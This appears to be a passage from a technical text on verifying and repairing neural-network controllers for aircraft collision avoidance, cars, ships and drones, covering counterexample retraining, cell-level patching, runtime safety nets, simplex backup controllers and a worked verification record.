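Road vehicles can sometimes enforce the limit themselves. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, analyse an obstacle detector that uses lidar, a laser range sensor. As a simple example, they suppose that it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

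$$y \ge ax + b$$

where a and b depend on the sensor. Suppose that a is 0.002 and b is zero. The car then detects a 10-centimetre obstacle within 50 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from 78 km/h. For 5-centimetre obstacles, the detection distance falls to 25 metres and the safe speed to 52 km/h. The car can obey the speed limit, but a road authority has to keep smaller obstacles off the road.

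The edge of the new domain needs checking because failures remain just outside it, so the limit needs a margin for measurement error. If a proof covers speeds of 1,000 feet per second and above, and the speed sensor can be wrong by 10, the proof is certain to apply only when the measured speed is at least 1,010. The vehicle may also start inside the domain and leave it during the manoeuvre, for example by slowing down in a turn.

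### Correcting the inputs

Some counterexamples reveal a specific fault, such as the angle that wrapped from −179.3 to +179.4 degrees. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine removes the jump, because the two directions become points only 0.023 apart on a circle of radius 1. Christensen and colleagues recommend this for HorizontalCAS but have not tried it. They suspect that wrapping makes the horizontal networks less accurate than the vertical ones, although in their final systems the horizontal networks match their table more often.

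The change requires a new network, so proofs about the old one no longer apply. It also makes bounding harder, because a box around the sines and cosines of a range of angles includes points that correspond to no real angle. For angles from 40 to 50 degrees, one corner of the box is 1.08 from the origin instead of 1.

If the system responds too late, engineers can extend its alerting range. Christensen and colleagues cite a requirement to detect head-on traffic at up to 14 nautical miles, or about 85,000 feet, whereas the research networks alert only within 60,760 feet. At the highest closing speed in the standard, the longer range adds 12 seconds of warning. The sensors have to work at that distance, and earlier alerts may be a nuisance. The recheck also has to begin beyond the new range, because the ownship may already have turned by the time the intruder reaches the old one.

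### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining adds the failed encounters to the training data. *SpecRepair* (2021) describes a loop in which a fast search finds counterexamples and the network trains on them together with its original data, with a penalty for violating the required property. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a formal verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds one, the loop continues, up to a fixed number of repairs. One of the paper's examples is an ACAS Xu network, but the property there is open-loop, so a repaired network still needs a closed-loop check.

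Retraining can fix a failure in one state and cause one in another, because the same weights determine the output in many states. Suppose a system turns when an intruder is within 5,000 feet, and a counterexample shows it should have turned at 5,500. If retraining raises the threshold to 5,600 feet for all intruders, the system will also turn earlier in encounters where waiting was safe.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, measured the effect on simulated ships. Each encounter starts from a random state. An optimiser then steers the other ship so that the ship in training breaks a collision rule, while the other ship obeys its own obligations. These encounters enter a training pool, and new ones replace the oldest as the ship learns. The comparison ships trained only on random encounters. The ranges below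 cover three optimisers, and each figure is an average over ten training runs:

| Test result | Trained on random encounters | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| **Random encounters** | | |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Ship obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Ship broke a rule, as a share of all encounters | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
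| **Encounters chosen to cause violations** | | |
| Ship obeyed the rule when it applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Ship broke a rule, as a share of all encounters | 42.4% | 13.2–13.3% |

In the random encounters, the ships trained on counterexamples obeyed the rules more consistently but also got into more situations where a rule applied. The share of encounters with a violation therefore fell by less than one percentage point, and the ships reached their goals much less often. The improvement was much larger in the chosen encounters, but about one in thirty of these came from any given ship's training pool and the rest were of the same kind, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. Müller and colleagues did not formally verify the result.

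### Patching only the bad states

Some controllers allow a more precise repair. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use controllers that divide the states into cells and take one action in each, like the rounded version of ACAS Xu. Their program, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. It follows the initial set forward until it finds a possible failure.
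2. It looks for a different action in the last cell before the failure. If none helps, it goes back another step, because the car may already be too fast to stop.
3. It combines the repairs for all failures, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell.
4. It changes the selected cells and repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The last step checks whether the repair has just moved the failure elsewhere, since a new action can take the vehicle into states that the first analysis never reached. If the program returns a repaired controller, the analysis has certified the whole initial set for the stated duration. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

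Kresse and colleagues compared patching with retraining on a car that follows another at a safe distance. Some methods also knew the *losing set*, which contains the states from which a collision is unavoidable:

| Method | Knew the losing set | Controller outputs changed | Certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | No | 12.6% | Yes |
| Retraining by trial and error | No | 41.4% | No |
| ReachECO | Yes | 8.2% | Yes |
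| Retraining on failures, same kind of controller | Yes | 96.9% | Yes |
| Retraining on failures, ordinary neural network | Yes | 47.8% | Yes |

The average score of the five controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after patching. In a spacecraft docking task, one controller had failed in about 24 per cent of sampled runs from the initial set. ReachECO certified it after changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, in just over an hour.

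The method needs a controller with a finite number of cells, so engineers would have to round the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks before applying it to them. The search also takes a lot of computation when the mistake happens many steps before the failure. All three test systems have few state variables.

### A safety net for the network

A runtime safeguard overrides some of the network's outputs without changing the network. Christensen and colleagues propose a *safety net* of this kind for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Before flight, a program runs the network at every grid point of the original table. Where the network's advisory differs from the table's, the program stores the table's advisory in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the list, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise, it issues the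 network's.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The time per advisory is negligible for a system that updates once a second. The memory saving is less clear. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS Xu table, which is much larger than the tables in their tests. A plain list of advisories, with one byte for each grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. That is less than either safety net, and the list would give the same advisories without a network. A more compact exception list could reduce the VerticalCAS total to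 an estimated 20 MiB. The approach may save more memory on a full-scale system, but Christensen and colleagues have not built one.

The system is guaranteed to agree with the table at every grid point, but this does not make the table safe, so any collision that the table's advisories cause remains possible. Rounding also creates new boundaries where the advisory can change. HorizontalCAS has grid points at distances of 21,000 and 25,000 feet, so intruders at 22,990 and 23,010 feet round to different grid points and can receive different advisories. The bearing grid points are 9 degrees apart, which is about 7,500 feet at a distance of 48,000 feet. Between grid points, the advisories can also differ from those of the original table, which interpolates.

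Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that checked whole boxes of states instead of points. This covers the gaps between points, but the check was limited to encounters at equal altitude and one pair of speeds. Engineers still have to follow complete encounters with either version switched on. Rounding makes this easier, as it did in Bak and Tran's backward search.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

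Another safeguard is a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, called a *simplex architecture*. A high-performance controller normally drives the vehicle, and a monitor switches to the backup if a safety violation is imminent. Some designers verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. Others have the system keep recalculating a safe path during operation, so that the vehicle can always fall back on the latest one.

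Bansal and colleagues apply this to cars that use a neural network to detect objects. In the four fatal crashes they review, the driving system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. Their monitor detects obstacles with a simpler geometric method that doesn't need to classify them. If it finds a dangerous obstacle that the network missed, it triggers a corrective action such as braking. The method takes about 40 milliseconds per lidar scan on one processor core. The guarantee depends on the detection limits described earlier and assumes that messages between the components always arrive on time.

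The switch adds a decision boundary. Suppose a monitor allows half a second for reaction and the backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At speed v, it takes over when a stationary obstacle is closer than

$$d(v) = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{16}$$

At 20 metres per second, this distance is 35 metres. A car 35.1 metres away stays with the main controller, which may steer round the obstacle, but a car 34.9 metres away brakes. After half a second of braking, the second car has slowed to 16 metres per second and is 25.9 metres from the obstacle. The limit at that speed is only 24 metres, so a monitor without memory returns control to the main controller, and a moment later the car has to brake again.

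Hysteresis, such as braking until the car has stopped, prevents this chattering but keeps the car in the backup mode for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) suggests that hysteresis might be unnecessary if the region from which the backup can recover is large enough, but leaves this to future tests. The paper's monitor took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, out of a 50-millisecond control period. The handover timing has to allow for the worst case. Tests should include starts on both sides of the handover boundary and encounters that cross it more than once.

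### Committing to one manoeuvre

A system can also choose a manoeuvre once and then stop reacting. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an Amazon drone that detects aircraft less than a kilometre away, often only seconds before they meet. The drone moves to the edge of a tube with a radius of 30 metres around its planned route, flies parallel to the route, and starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began. It keeps its forward speed as close to the plan as possible, so it chooses only the direction in which it leaves the route.

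They compare two rules for this choice, both of which assume that the intruder will fly straight. The simpler one moves the drone directly away from the point where it expects the intruder to pass. The other allows for the fact that cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. The errors then lie mostly in the plane that contains both velocities, so the drone moves at right angles to that plane:

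$$n = \frac{v_o \times v_i}{\|v_o \times v_i\|}, \qquad d = -\operatorname{sgn}(m \cdot n)\, n$$

Here v_o and v_i are the velocities of the drone and the intruder, m points from the drone to the intruder's expected position at closest approach, and d is the direction of the manoeuvre. If both aircraft fly level on different headings, the drone climbs or descends.

In 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision without a manoeuvre:

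| | Away from the expected point | Away from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the manoeuvre failed to prevent | 33 | 25 |
| Collisions that the manoeuvre caused | 48 | 9 |
| Risk ratio | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Risk ratio without balloons | 19.3% | 8.0% |

Hot-air balloons account for 566 of the original collisions, and both rules prevented all but one. The overall risk ratios therefore depend heavily on how many balloons the sample contains. Which rule works better depends on the available space. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the risk ratio for moving away from the plane rose to 12.7 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for the simpler rule. When moving away from the plane, the drone mostly chose vertical manoeuvres, so it could no longer move as far.

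A boundary between directions remains even when the drone commits to one. If the expected position is less than 1 metre from the plane, the drone moves down by default. In level flight, it climbs when it expects the intruder to pass 1.1 metres below but descends when it expects 0.9 metres, and the two manoeuvres end 60 metres apart in altitude. However, the drone chooses only once, so later measurements cannot make it reverse. Testers have only one direction to vary instead of a long sequence of advisories.

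A drone that has committed to a manoeuvre cannot respond if the intruder turns. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and turning at 3 degrees per second moves 128 metres sideways in ten seconds, more than four times the drone's displacement. But a late correction could also be harmful. If the drone moves sideways at 6 metres per second, reversing with five seconds left would bring it back to its original route just as the intruder arrives. Callari and colleagues argue that corrections have little benefit in such short encounters, but they did not test any. Their simulated aircraft can turn, so the risk ratios include some of the harm from not reacting. The case for committing is weaker for an airliner, which has more time and room to correct its path.

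### A worked record

A useful record shows how far the failure extended and what the recheck covered. In one of Kresse and colleagues' tests, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the car in 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed cells, so the violation may have been a rare failure or a result of over-approximation in the analysis.

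A simpler example can be checked by hand. A car closes on another at 20 metres per second. Once a second, its controller either holds the speed or brakes at 6 metres per second squared until the closing speed is zero. The gap shrinks by 33.3 metres during braking. The original controller brakes when the gap is below 50 metres.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 72 m apart, closing at 20 m/s |
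| Sequence of commands | Hold at 72 m, hold at 52 m, brake at 32 m |
| Outcome | Contact at 4 m/s |
| Earlier tests | Starts every 10 m from 65 to 145 m, all safe |
| Neighbouring starts tried | 69 and 74 m are safe; 70 and 73 m end in contact |
| Failing region | 70 to 73.3 m, and the same band 20 m closer or every 20 m farther away |
| Change made | Brake instead of holding between 50 and 60 m |
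| Set rechecked | Every start from 50 to 150 m at 20 m/s |
| Result | The car stops with at least 6.7 m to spare |

The recheck needs no further simulation, because the car covers 20 metres between decisions and so now always begins to brake between 40 and 60 metres from the other car. The record should include the closing speed, because the result does not hold at every speed. At 22 metres per second, a car that starts 60 metres away first brakes at 38 metres but needs 40.3 metres to stop, so it still collides.
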